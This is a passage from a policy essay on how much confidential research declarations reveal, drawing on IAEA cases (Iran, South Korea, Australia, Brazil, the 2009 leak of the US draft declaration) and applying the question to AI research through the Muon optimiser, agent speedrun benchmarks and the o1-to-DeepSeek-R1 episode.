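More technical detail in the October letter would not have solved this, because there was no P-2 entry to put it in. A single line naming the company and mentioning mechanical tests of centrifuge rotors would have given inspectors an address and a reason to ask. The protocol may not have produced even that line, because a first declaration describes research as it stands on a chosen date, and the company had stopped work in June 2003.

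Inspectors knew about the project but lacked a reliable idea of its size. Iran had said that it made all the components domestically. By the IAEA's June 2004 report, it had acknowledged importing magnets from Asian suppliers and making the composite rotors in a workshop on a military site. The company's owner had also asked a European intermediary about buying 4,000 magnets suitable for P-2 centrifuges, and had mentioned possible larger orders. He said he did this to attract the supplier, and Iran said that the intermediary never delivered any magnets. The IAEA asked how these enquiries fitted a research programme that had produced seven rotors.

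In October, after several requests, Iran handed over the contract and the contractor's report. The IAEA reported in November 2004 that these papers appeared to support Iran's account of the work in 2002 and 2003. But the agency still questioned whether nothing had happened between the arrival of the drawings in about 1995 and the contract in 2002, because the contractor had adapted the design remarkably quickly even though, according to Iran, he had only just seen it.

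If Iran had declared a number of rotors or a budget, the IAEA would have had a figure to compare with the magnets from the start. Neither figure would have revealed how to make a rotor. The IAEA doesn't ask for either in its guidelines, but the Iranian case is a good reason to include a measure of scale in a general description.

Because Iran kept the project secret, outsiders also learned more about it from the investigation than they would have from an honest declaration. Under the protocol, Iran could have given only a general description, such as "mechanical testing of centrifuge rotors". The IAEA's September 2004 report, which the board released to the public, mentions composite rotors and a "sub-critical" design, in which the rotor spins below the speed at which it starts to bend.

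Iran's first declarations under the protocol, which it was applying voluntarily before ratification, went more smoothly. Two IAEA staff members travelled to Tehran in May 2004 to explain the guidelines, and Iran submitted the declarations a few days later, describing them as open to clarification. The agency sent comments on 2 July, and its inspectors discussed them in Iran later that month. The agency found that Iran provided clarifications promptly. By contrast, according to a correction to the IAEA's June report, important information about the P-2 "has frequently required repeated requests", though the new declarations did mention the P-2 as a subject of future research.

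### South Korea's laser experiments

Unlike Iran's rotor tests, South Korea's laser enrichment used nuclear material, so the older safeguards agreement already required the government to report it. The exemption from technical detail in the research articles was therefore irrelevant.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes the agency's attempts to inspect a laser centre at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. The agency asked to visit in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. The requests were for voluntary cooperation because South Korea's Additional Protocol was not yet in force. The protocol took effect on 19 February 2004, and inspectors entered the centre in March, but the government would not let them take environmental samples until it had submitted its declaration. The government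 still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

On 23 August 2004, with its first declaration, South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium in 2000. They had used the atomic vapour method to produce about 200 milligrams, enriched to 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most. Nuclear weapons typically use kilograms of uranium enriched to around 90 per cent.

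The scientists had done this within a larger project on separating stable isotopes, including those of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. Ruritania openly declares the same change, from stable isotopes to uranium, in the IAEA's model entry. A longer account of the gadolinium work would have given inspectors details about lasers and vapour, but not the fact they needed, which was that someone had also put uranium in the machine.

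The South Korean government said it had discovered the experiments only in June 2004. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Misadventures* reports that the research institute did not tell its ministry until late that month, apparently because it thought it could conceal such a small amount. If so, a more demanding form would not have helped, because the officials filling it in did not know about the experiments.

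Having to prepare a declaration may have helped a great deal to bring the experiments to light. The government learned of them while its first declaration was coming due, and the timing suggests that officials asked questions they had not asked before. The prospect of environmental sampling could equally have persuaded the scientists to speak. The IAEA's account does not establish which mattered more.

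Inspectors arrived a week after the disclosure. Over several visits, they interviewed scientists, went to the manufacturers of laser components, sealed the main parts of the dismantled equipment and took samples. Agency experts also modelled the declared experimental set-up on a computer to check whether it could have reached the enrichment levels that South Korea reported, and found that it could. By then the agency knew far more about the experiment than any research declaration would contain, and it had a specific reason to seek that detail.

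The follow-up also exposed gaps in South Korea's August declaration. Only the agency's inspections revealed some of the work on turning uranium compounds into metal. In October, South Korea acknowledged a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979 to 1981 after the agency, drawing on open sources, asked about it. A more detailed description of the laser work would not have revealed either activity.

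South Korea argued that the declaration had to come first, and Iran made a similar argument in its March 2004 comments, although it had allowed the visits anyway. The argument has some basis in the protocol, which defines many visits by what the state has declared. It also means that a reluctant government may be able to delay the later steps by putting off the first declaration.

### Classified lasers and concealed centrifuges

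Australia had to declare research that it could not describe in full. An Australian company, Silex Systems, developed SILEX, a molecular laser process for enriching uranium, near Sydney. In 2001 the United States and Australia classified the details. Australia's Additional Protocol had been in force since 1997, and classification did not entitle Australia to leave the research out of its declarations.

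The level of detail in the Ruritanian entry would suit such a project. The company, its location, the purpose of the work and the use of lasers on a uranium compound were already public. Inspectors who wanted to know whether the laboratory was enriching more uranium than it reported would look at the size of the equipment, the material going through it and the traces left behind. The exact laser frequencies and pulse timings would be far more useful to a foreign engineer than to an inspector. More detail on the method would have added risk for little benefit, though a figure for how much material the equipment could process might have been useful, as in Iran.

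This judgement is based on the rules and the technology. The Australian case is weak evidence that the system works, because Australia had good relations with the IAEA and no known wish to build a bomb. Successful inspections also leave few public records, so an outsider can't tell how much the agency had to ask or see.

In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors fully view the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying it needed to protect its own technology. Ordinary safeguards applied because the plant was to process uranium, and Brazil had not signed an Additional Protocol. Later that year the two sides agreed that parts of the machines would stay hidden while inspectors checked the surrounding pipes and the uranium going in and coming out.

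Rosenthal and colleagues record that in October 1996 Brazil already wanted complementary access only for resolving a question or an inconsistency. It proposed deleting the words that also let inspectors check a location for undeclared nuclear material and activities.

A fuller written description would have been a poor substitute for access at Resende. Everyone already knew where the centrifuges were and what they were for. Describing their bearings or rotors would have revealed what Brazil wanted to protect, and inspectors would still have had to measure the uranium. If they had wanted to know whether the design came from abroad, they would have needed to see the machines, because a description by the Brazilian government would not have been convincing.

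### Equipment at a place, and a right to visit it

The IAEA can accept short descriptions because nuclear work leaves evidence where it was done. In November 1997, inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a research reactor site in Seoul. The particles came from an experiment in 1982. The agency was cautious about the result because this kind of sampling was new, but later samples confirmed it. South Korea acknowledged the experiment in March 2004.

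Iran's concealment did not remove all the evidence at the Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran, where it had tested centrifuges. The authorities refused sampling in March 2003, moved the equipment out and renovated part of a building. Inspectors who returned in August still collected samples that called Iran's account into question. But the IAEA reported that the renovation had interfered with its work, because it could no longer see the equipment in position or take samples around it.

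Inspectors had less evidence at Lavisan-Shian, another site in Tehran, which Iran had razed before they arrived in June 2004. Iran gave them a list of eleven activities at a former research centre there but refused, on security grounds, to list the equipment. The agency took environmental samples and examined documents, but it could not compare the eleven descriptions with the rooms where the work took place.

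Research without nuclear material is harder to check, even when the buildings are still standing. A workshop that makes centrifuge rotors, for example, may contain no uranium for a sample to pick up. In June 2004 the IAEA called the production of centrifuge components "inherently difficult to verify" and warned that it could not offer the same kind of assurance about it as about the diversion of nuclear material.

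Inspectors can use evidence only if they can reach it. South Korea kept them out of its laser centre for more than a year. In April 2004, inspectors did no verification at several Iranian military workshops because Iran and the IAEA did not agree on the terms of access until the following month. They also disagreed about how open earlier visits had been. The IAEA reported "managed access" to workshops in January 2004, but Iran replied that inspectors had been given full and unrestricted access.

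Algorithmic research would give inspectors much less to compare. A laboratory can test a new training method on the chips it already uses for other work, so inspectors may find no purchase that is inconsistent with its declaration. Staff could also delete or move the relevant code within a 24-hour notice period.

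## What the accidental publication of a US declaration showed

States normally rely on the IAEA to keep their declarations confidential, so outsiders almost never see how much a real one reveals. In May 2009, however, the United States accidentally published the draft of its first declaration, *The List of Sites, Locations, Facilities, and Activities Declared* (U.S. Government Printing Office, 2009). Anyone could then read the research entries and judge what a rival might learn from them.

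### The promise in Article 15

Rosenthal and colleagues know of no case in which the IAEA broke the duty of confidentiality in its older safeguards agreements. The secretariat's first two drafts of the Additional Protocol relied on that duty. The third added one sentence requiring the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" for handling confidential information.

In July 1996 Japan objected to the negotiating committee that stronger safeguards would give the IAEA much more confidential information, but the draft protocol had no mechanism for protecting it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex of principles and procedures for protecting confidential information. Spain wanted the protocol to spell out the agency's responsibilities after a leak. Germany proposed that every member state treat a leak by an IAEA employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and Korea suggested that an independent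 commission of a few states monitor the rules. Brazil pointed out how hard it would be to prosecute an inspector who disclosed information after leaving the agency. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Brazil tried to use this difficulty to limit what states had to tell the agency.

The secretariat agreed to a fuller article but wanted to keep the practical measures out of the treaty because it expected to keep improving them. Article 15 follows that advice. It requires the IAEA's rules to cover how confidential information is handled, staff employment conditions and the procedure after an actual or alleged breach. The governing board approves the rules and reviews them periodically. The article sets no penalties and leaves the secretariat and the board to decide who should do what after a leak.

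Article 15 also binds only the IAEA. It offers no protection if a government mishandles its own declaration before sending it to Vienna.

### How the draft reached a public website

US law requires the president to send the draft declaration to Congress 60 days before it goes to the IAEA. *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, traces the problems with the 2009 draft back to its labels. The Department of Energy, the Department of Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supplied the entries and treated them as "Official Use Only", a US marking for sensitive material that is not classified, but nobody put that marking on each page of the combined 266-page document. IAEA software had stamped nearly every page "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", the agency's highest level, which has no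 legal force in the United States. The State Department then used a third label, "Sensitive but Unclassified", in the message it drafted for the president.

The White House delivered the package to the House of Representatives on 5 May. The House parliamentarian read the one-page message but not the declaration, and concluded that an unclassified document could be published. A clerk was less sure, so she locked the draft in a safe while she consulted a colleague, the House security office, the White House clerk's office and an IAEA official in New York. The official told her, correctly, that member states may decide whether to publish their declarations. On 6 May she sent the draft to the printing office, where staff scanned the pages without reading them, and it went online the next day.

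Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, found the file and reposted it on 1 June. The printing office took its own copy down a day later and recalled the printed volumes. By then people around the world had downloaded tens of thousands of copies, according to *GAO*, Aftergood's post for the federation about the audit.

GAO held every agency and office that had prepared or published the draft partly responsible, though it commended the clerk for her efforts. None of these failures involved the IAEA's confidentiality rules, but they show that confidentiality alone can protect a declaration only if every office that handles the document keeps it confidential, including offices in the declaring country.

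### What the research entries gave away

Argonne National Laboratory, a government laboratory, declared work on separating the components of used fuel from civilian reactors. It wanted to recover actinides such as uranium and plutonium for reuse in advanced reactors, and to seal the waste products in a durable material. It listed solvent extraction, ion exchange and electrochemical methods, and described the tests as "cold", meaning that they used simulants instead of real used fuel. The project was 20 per cent complete.

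Argonne's work is reprocessing research, one of the most sensitive subjects in the protocol, but the declaration would help a would-be proliferator very little. Solvent extraction, in which one liquid draws chosen elements out of another, has been the standard industrial method for decades. Argonne named several broad families of methods but didn't give its chemicals, concentrations or results. The mention of simulants is more useful to an inspector than to an imitator, because an inspector who found real used fuel in the experiment would know that it contradicted the declaration.

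Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which also designs nuclear weapons, gave more detail about its techniques. It was modelling fuel for a fast reactor, a type that works without slowing its neutrons. The entry divides the project into parts, including the properties of metal fuels, the behaviour of steel cladding (the tube around the fuel) under irradiation and the response of whole fuel assemblies. For most of these, Livermore says what kind of simulation it will use. A specialist could therefore see which tools the laboratory considered suitable, and so learn its approach in some detail, but would still have to write or obtain the software, find the data and do the calculations.

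The reactor company Westinghouse declared a feasibility study of cladding based on silicon carbide, a hard ceramic. It planned to design and make the cladding and to test specimens containing fuel in a reactor, in a project running from 2005 to 2028. The entry discloses the approach by naming the material. A competitor would learn that Westinghouse thought silicon carbide worth more than two decades of work, but not how to make a long, thin, leak-tight tube from a brittle ceramic, which is much of the difficulty.

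A competitor could probably learn more from another Westinghouse entry. The company was redesigning test fuel for a reactor in Ukraine whose usual fuel supplier was Russian. Westinghouse named two design changes, one of which should prevent a fault where control rods fail to go all the way into the core. It added that the new fuel had to work alongside the competitor's fuel in the same core. The Russian supplier could see from these few lines what its rival was trying to fix and when it hoped to finish. The lines come close to disclosing the central idea behind the redesign, although nobody could manufacture the fuel from them. They also have little to do with weapons, so they could easily pass a check for proliferation risks.

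Westinghouse gave far less detail about the control systems of its AP1000 reactor, describing both the activity and its objective as finalising the design. All these entries fall under the same article of the protocol, so the level of detail seems to have depended a good deal on who filled in the form.

The government laboratories reported progress as a percentage, which may be a useful model. An entry such as "20 per cent complete" helps an inspector follow a project from year to year without revealing whether the method works.

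### Treasure maps and trade secrets

Senator Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, called the release "a virtual treasure map for terrorists" (The Washington Times, 2009). A retired general told the newspaper that enemies could use the list to plan attacks or to target people who worked at the sites. In the PBS News Hour's *List of U.S. Nuclear Sites Mistakenly Released on Web* (2009), Energy Secretary Steven Chu said he was greatly concerned about one store of highly enriched uranium. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, compared the release to telling a thief where the vault is in your house.

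All of these objections are about locations, and no critic in either report claimed that a research description would teach someone to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel.

Officials from the three agencies that had supplied the entries told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. Most of the information was already public. The Department of Energy asked its laboratories to review their security but did not increase it anywhere. Among the sites licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one power plant expressed concern but then decided its existing measures were sufficient.

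This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agencies never formally assessed the damage. They considered an assessment unnecessary because they had already checked the text several times before it went to Congress. The finding therefore rests largely on the judgement of the agencies that had approved the document. A foreign laboratory that learned something useful would also have had no reason to say so.

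The same officials said the declaration should never have become public, because collecting the information in one place made it sensitive. Aftergood replied that a document that does no harm when released is "not sensitive in any meaningful sense of the word". He thought GAO should have questioned the secrecy instead of recommending stricter handling. He also rejected Senator Bond's description of the Federation of American Scientists as a fringe group that wanted to disclose the country's vulnerabilities. Aftergood wrote that the audit showed the document did not disclose any vulnerabilities.

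Aftergood's argument is persuasive for the research entries, which contain very little that could help a bomb-maker. It is less persuasive for the site diagrams, because a few months without incident cannot show whether a convenient list makes a rare attack slightly easier. The officials were also right that a collection can reveal more than its parts. Read together, the research entries show how much effort the United States was putting into fast reactors and the reuse of nuclear fuel. That revealed little new in this case, because the Department of Energy had already promoted most of these programmes to Congress, as the non-proliferation specialist Henry Sokolski pointed out to The Washington Times.

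Some officials worried that the disclosure could do commercial harm. One from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the Federation of American Scientists that figures on enrichment capacity might help foreign competitors of US companies, though Aftergood knew of no sign that they had. GAO reported a similar concern about actual annual production at licensed sites, where the public normally sees only how much a plant is allowed to produce. These figures came from other parts of the declaration, but the concern complicates the case for adding a measure of scale to research entries, because a number that would have helped inspectors in Iran without revealing any know-how could still be a trade secret. A broad range, such as fewer than ten staff or more than a hundred, might be enough for inspectors and less useful to competitors.

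An official with the rank of ambassador feared instead that if other countries saw how cursory the American reporting was, they would soon cut their own cooperation with the IAEA to the same minimum. Aftergood found this astonishing, and nothing in his account suggests that any country did so. But the worry is reasonable for an agreement in which rivals read each other's declarations, since each side could treat the other's shortest entry as the standard.

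### What the vetting left out

The published draft is a poor test of how well a general description protects secret research, because the United States kept such research out of it. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it has no treaty obligation to accept safeguards or an Additional Protocol. It accepted both voluntarily, and adopted the protocol partly to encourage other countries to adopt one. Congress barred the declaration from including classified information, or any information of direct national security significance about sites connected with the Departments of Defense or Energy.

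Counterintelligence, export control and security offices at the national laboratories reviewed the entries first, followed by the site managers and then headquarters. The Department of Defense also checked the combined list. The reviewers had the opportunity and the legal right to remove any short description that would have revealed something important.

An entry for classified work, like the laser enrichment project that Australia had to declare, would be a much better test, but such entries rarely become public. Aftergood told The Washington Times that the only other release he knew of was a partial leak of Iraq's declaration under Saddam Hussein. The American case therefore suggests only that a government can describe the purpose and approach of vetted civilian research without apparent harm to national security, in a field where the main approaches are already well known.

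### The missing papers on fission

Leaving a project out of a declaration can also reveal it, just as Bostrom warned that trying to hide an idea can draw attention to it. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, while scientists in several countries were publishing on fission. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) write in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* that papers on atomic subjects disappeared from scientific journals at the end of that year.

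Flyorov kept looking for new research while he served as an air force lieutenant during the war. According to the biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign articles on uranium had stopped after appearing regularly, and he concluded that other countries were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to several scientists and officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to start its own programme.

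He was right about the American and British work, but his letter may not have changed Soviet policy. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, doubted that the letter alone would have been enough. Soviet intelligence had also obtained the British government's Maud Report, which concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. Secret information on foreign bomb work had been reaching Moscow since the autumn of 1941, and in September 1942 the government ordered uranium research to resume, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues.

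Flyorov inferred the purpose of the Western research from the missing papers, but they revealed nothing about its methods. He could infer this only because he knew how much physicists had been publishing before. Someone who reads a country's declarations every year similarly learns what to expect from them. If a state describes forty projects in a paragraph each and a forty-first in four words, the short entry stands out. A state with one sensitive project may therefore protect it better by keeping all its entries equally brief.

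## How much a short description gives away in AI research

Keeping every entry equally brief protects a sensitive project only if its secret is too long to fit in one. In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei, who runs the AI company, warned about industrial espionage and said his industry has "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code".

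The sum is plausible. Amodei said in the same interview that the industry was moving towards models that cost $1 billion or more to train. A change that cuts the cost of a $1 billion training run by a tenth saves $100 million the first time a company uses it. But he gave no example, and he was asking the US government to help companies like his defend themselves against spies.

His remark also leaves open how much a rival could do without the code. A few lines of code can contain the full method, but a declaration would include at most a sentence about the idea behind them. The rival would still have to write the code and find out whether it works.

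### One training method at four levels of detail

Muon, an optimiser published in 2024, is a good test case because its code and its effect are both public. An optimiser is the part of a training program that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text. Muon comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, developers later used Muon to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

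A network stores most of its parameters in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Common older optimisers work out an adjustment for each number separately. Muon works on the adjustment to a whole matrix. This adjustment is usually strong in a few directions and weak in many others, and Muon gives them all roughly equal strength. If the adjustment is written as G = USVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and S their strengths, Muon replaces it with something close to UVᵀ.

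Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon divides the matrix by its overall size and then applies a quick formula five times. Each time, the formula turns each strength s into as + bs³ + cs⁵, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A very small strength grows about 3.4-fold at each step, while the other two terms limit the growth of strengths already near 1. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 blog post by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, shows the whole calculation in eleven lines of code. In one check, strengths that initially differed more than 300-fold all ended up between about 0.2 and 1.2.

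| Level of detail | A description of Muon | What an experienced rival gains |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a language model to the same standard in less time | Almost nothing, since every developer wants this |
| Approach | Look for an optimiser that treats each matrix as a whole | A place to search, with many methods to try |
| Central idea | Give every direction in the adjustment about the same strength | Enough to write a first version and test it |
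| Full recipe | The formula, its constants, the other settings and a way to share the work among chips | The rest of the time saved |

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) lists the contest's early records with their times. The first version of the Muon optimiser cut training time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Two later records, one that refined Muon and one that spread its extra work across the chips, together cut the time by a further 23 per cent. The engineering therefore sped up training about as much as the idea did. A competent team that knew the idea could probably have done the engineering, but tuning the old optimiser would not have led it to Muon.

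Some of the recipe comes only from experiment. In Prime Intellect's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3 searched for better constants and found a set that brought the strengths almost exactly to 1. This was a clear improvement in theory, but the language model trained with the new constants was slightly worse.

### What agents do with a hint

Zhao, Magka and colleagues used the same records to measure how much of an advance an AI agent can recover from a description. In each of 19 tasks, the agent received the code of one record and had to match the next one, sometimes with a hint about what the human contestants had changed. The hint was pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a prose description, a miniature scientific paper, or a combination of these.

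The agent's score was the share of the human speed-up it recovered. If the contestants cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent cut it to nine, the agent scored 50 per cent. The team tested four models from early 2025 in 6,840 runs.

Without a hint, no agent recovered more than 20 per cent on average. OpenAI's o3-mini, which generally made the best use of hints, recovered 40 to 43 per cent with pseudocode, depending on how it organised its search, but only 16 to 26 per cent with the prose description alone. Its best result was 46 per cent, with all three hints. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

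The condition without a hint is the most relevant to a declaration, because those agents knew the purpose but nothing about the method. Even the shortest hints came from the finished code, so they gave the central idea and part of the recipe. The benchmark therefore has no condition that matches an approach-level description. It shows that agents in early 2025 often couldn't carry out an idea even after it was explained to them.

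In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested levels of detail closer to those that matter here. For each of 20 classic computer science algorithms, they retrained small models to stop recalling it, then gave them programming problems that needed it, with a time limit to rule out slower methods. The models received the task alone, the task with a high-level hint about the approach, or the task with a step-by-step explanation in words. Each model made 128 attempts at each algorithm for each kind of hint.

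| Model | Task only | With the approach | With the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |

On average, the approach raised the success rate by 5 to 9 percentage points and the steps raised it by about another 33, so most of the gain came from the steps. But the gains differed greatly between algorithms.

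One problem was to find the item that makes up more than half of a long list while using very little memory. The solution is to keep one candidate and a counter, add one whenever the next item matches the candidate, subtract one whenever it doesn't, and take a new candidate when the counter reaches zero. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never found this method from the task alone or with the high-level hint, but it succeeded every time when given the steps.

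The result was the opposite for the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The high-level hint raised the same model's success rate from 42 to 88 per cent, and the steps added nothing. Disclosing the general approach can therefore be almost harmless for one method and give away nearly everything for another, so whoever writes the description has to know which kind of method it is.

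These results probably overstate how much a hint helps someone who has never seen the method. Retraining does not reliably erase knowledge, so a hint may have triggered what remained in the models rather than helped them work out the method anew. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones.

Newer and larger models can do much more without any hint. In August 2026 Prime Intellect reported 153 runs with 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents had no internet access and were told only that a better method than their starting code existed. The starting code needed 3,290 steps and the best human entry 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 81.7 per cent of the gap. Opus 5 closed 53.6 per cent, Kimi K3 52.2 per cent and GPT-5.5 8.1 per cent.

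These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because the contest, time limit and measure were different, but they show how quickly such results go out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) makes the same point about MLE-bench, a test based on machine-learning competitions, where the best score rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026.

The ideas that worked for Prime Intellect's agents all resembled published ones, so they may have been in the models' training data. An earlier experiment by the company suggests that access to existing ideas matters a great deal. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents that could read the contest's public entries carried out about 10,000 runs and beat the human record of 2,990 steps, reaching 2,930. When the company required them to use only new ideas, they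 couldn't improve on the baseline. A leaked idea is valuable to agents like these because they are good at using other people's ideas but poor at coming up with their own. However, the entries they read were working code, which gives away far more than a short description.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four AI agents 100 full papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and asked them to reproduce one result from each. Where the researchers had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent reproduced 41 per cent of the results. Where they had released no code, the best agent reproduced 15 per cent. A declaration would contain far less detail than a paper, so these results look reassuring.

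This result is less reassuring if a leading laboratory might read the declaration. Muse Spark 1.2 did best of the four agents on papers without code, but it had closed only 8.7 per cent of the gap in Prime Intellect's test, which means that much stronger agents exist. Failed attempts also used only 29 per cent of their computing budget on average, which suggests that agents often gave up too early. Human researchers have also done better, reproducing 162 of 255 papers without using the original code in an earlier effort cited by Salunkhe and colleagues.

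*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about agents, but it covers only four papers, the newest from 2023, and the models' training data may have included those methods.

### Why capable agents make a hint worth more

A hint saves its reader from trying things that don't work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally promising ideas and only one is right. It will test about 50 on average before finding the right one, but only about five if a hint narrows the list to ten. The hint helps only if the laboratory can carry out each test properly and recognise success, which DeepSeek-R1 failed to do in 2025. Better agents remove that obstacle. They also make vague hints more useful, because a laboratory that can do 10,000 small runs can try every reasonable interpretation.

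However, a hint saves agents little if they can find the idea on their own. In the August test, almost every model found the same winning ideas, and they differed mainly in how they ran their experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one disappointing run, or took their own mistakes as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful method because of its own scaling bugs. The best models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed.

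This kind of judgement is AI's equivalent of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi found in bomb design, but a company can now buy some of this judgement by paying for a better model. A hint therefore helps a reader with strong agents most when the published literature wouldn't suggest the idea, and a laboratory also has most reason to keep such ideas secret.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

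The best-known case of a rival following a short description began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI disclosed the model's purpose, to do better on hard problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It also disclosed its approach, improving the model's chain of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes during training. It published curves showing that results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning before answering. But it didn't explain how the rewards worked or what data it had used, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users.

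About ten weeks later, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, with a paper explaining the method. The central idea can be stated briefly. DeepSeek gave a strong model problems whose answers a program could check and rewarded it for correct answers, and the model then developed long reasoning largely by itself.

The four months between o1 and R1 may not be the time a good laboratory needs to get from an approach to a recipe, because nobody knows when DeepSeek would have released such a model if OpenAI had announced nothing. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, and had applied it to mathematics. It was also building a stronger general model, which it released in December and used as the starting point for R1. This work might have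 led to a reasoning model anyway.

DeepSeek also had more than a description to work from. Anyone could use o1, so rivals could see that the approach worked and roughly how much it improved performance. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. If so, part of what DeepSeek learned came from the product rather than the description. Other companies released reasoning models in the same months, but they had all read the same announcement, so they can't show what would have happened without it.

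DeepSeek reported that two other methods, scoring each step of the reasoning separately and searching through a tree of possible steps, had not worked well. Both were compatible with what OpenAI had disclosed, so DeepSeek still had to do some experimenting to find a method that worked.

Amodei said in his interview that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company able to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as the leading American companies, and that its stock of chips was roughly on par with theirs. DeepSeek was therefore about as well prepared as any reader of OpenAI's description could have been. The case shows that such a reader can catch up within months of learning the approach and seeing it succeed, but not how much of that speed came from the approach, the proof that it worked, or the work DeepSeek was already doing.

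A confidential declaration would normally not include proof that the approach works, because it would come without a product that a rival could try. But it might arrive much earlier. If OpenAI had declared the same approach when the project started, a rival would have had a weaker hint but more time to use it.

### A few large gains or many small ones

How often such a secret exists depends on where progress in AI comes from. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. They estimate that, at 2023 computing budgets, the Transformer accounted for a factor of 352 and Chinchilla scaling for a factor of 3.7, out of a total of 3,360 that they could reconstruct. In small experiments, all the gains they measured or took from other studies came to less than 100-fold.

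The value of these ideas therefore depends on how much compute the reader has. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case of this, in which a better algorithm adds nothing until its owner has enough compute to use it.

Dependence on scale also makes ideas expensive to test. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with compute may look unimpressive, or even do harm, in a small experiment. Researchers might have to spend heavily before they could recognise its value. A rival that learned a leading laboratory had moved a method into its largest models would have the result of a test it might not have risked paying for.

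METR's study of the speedrun sorted 77 records, set between May 2024 and March 2026, by where the idea came from. Together, the records made training 31 times faster. Ideas contestants took directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented a factor of 1.6. Because these factors multiply, they can be compared fairly only on a logarithmic scale, where ideas taken directly account for more than half of the gain and invented ones for about a seventh. Most of the speed-up came from changes METR rated as shallow or moderate.

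The two studies don't really conflict. The speedrun started with a Transformer, so the largest idea of the previous decade was already in the code, and its models are too small to benefit from methods that only work at scale. Gundlach and colleagues looked at a longer period and extrapolated to much larger models, but did not study the reasoning models that followed o1.

Both studies also cover only published methods, so they miss the ideas that companies keep secret. Nobody outside the leading companies can therefore say how many secrets that can be stated in one sentence exist today. Amodei's remark is evidence that there are some. He would know, but he also had a reason to emphasise them.

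METR's figures show that methods spread easily, since contestants got most of their gains from work that others had made public. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers, and Amodei thought that spies might already be succeeding. If an idea would reach competitors within a few months anyway, declaring it can shorten its owner's lead by only those months.

### The hydrogen bomb and the centrifuge

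The design of the hydrogen bomb is a nuclear example of a secret that was largely an idea. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. American physicists had looked for a workable design since the 1940s, and Edward Teller and Stanisław Ulam found one in early 1951. In their design, the energy of X-rays from an ordinary fission bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel before it burns. The United States tested the design in November 1952, less than two years later.

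President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would continue to work on a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists knew the goal from then on, but they arrived at the central idea of the American design only in about 1954 and tested it in November 1955. Announcing the goal did not give away the idea, even though the idea fits into one sentence, which the US government kept classified until 1979.

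An idea close to the right one was not enough either. In 1946 Klaus Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann filed a secret patent for a design that used radiation to compress fuel, but in a different arrangement from the one that later worked. Fuchs passed it to the Soviet Union. Neither country could use it directly, and its importance became clear only after Teller and Ulam found the working design.

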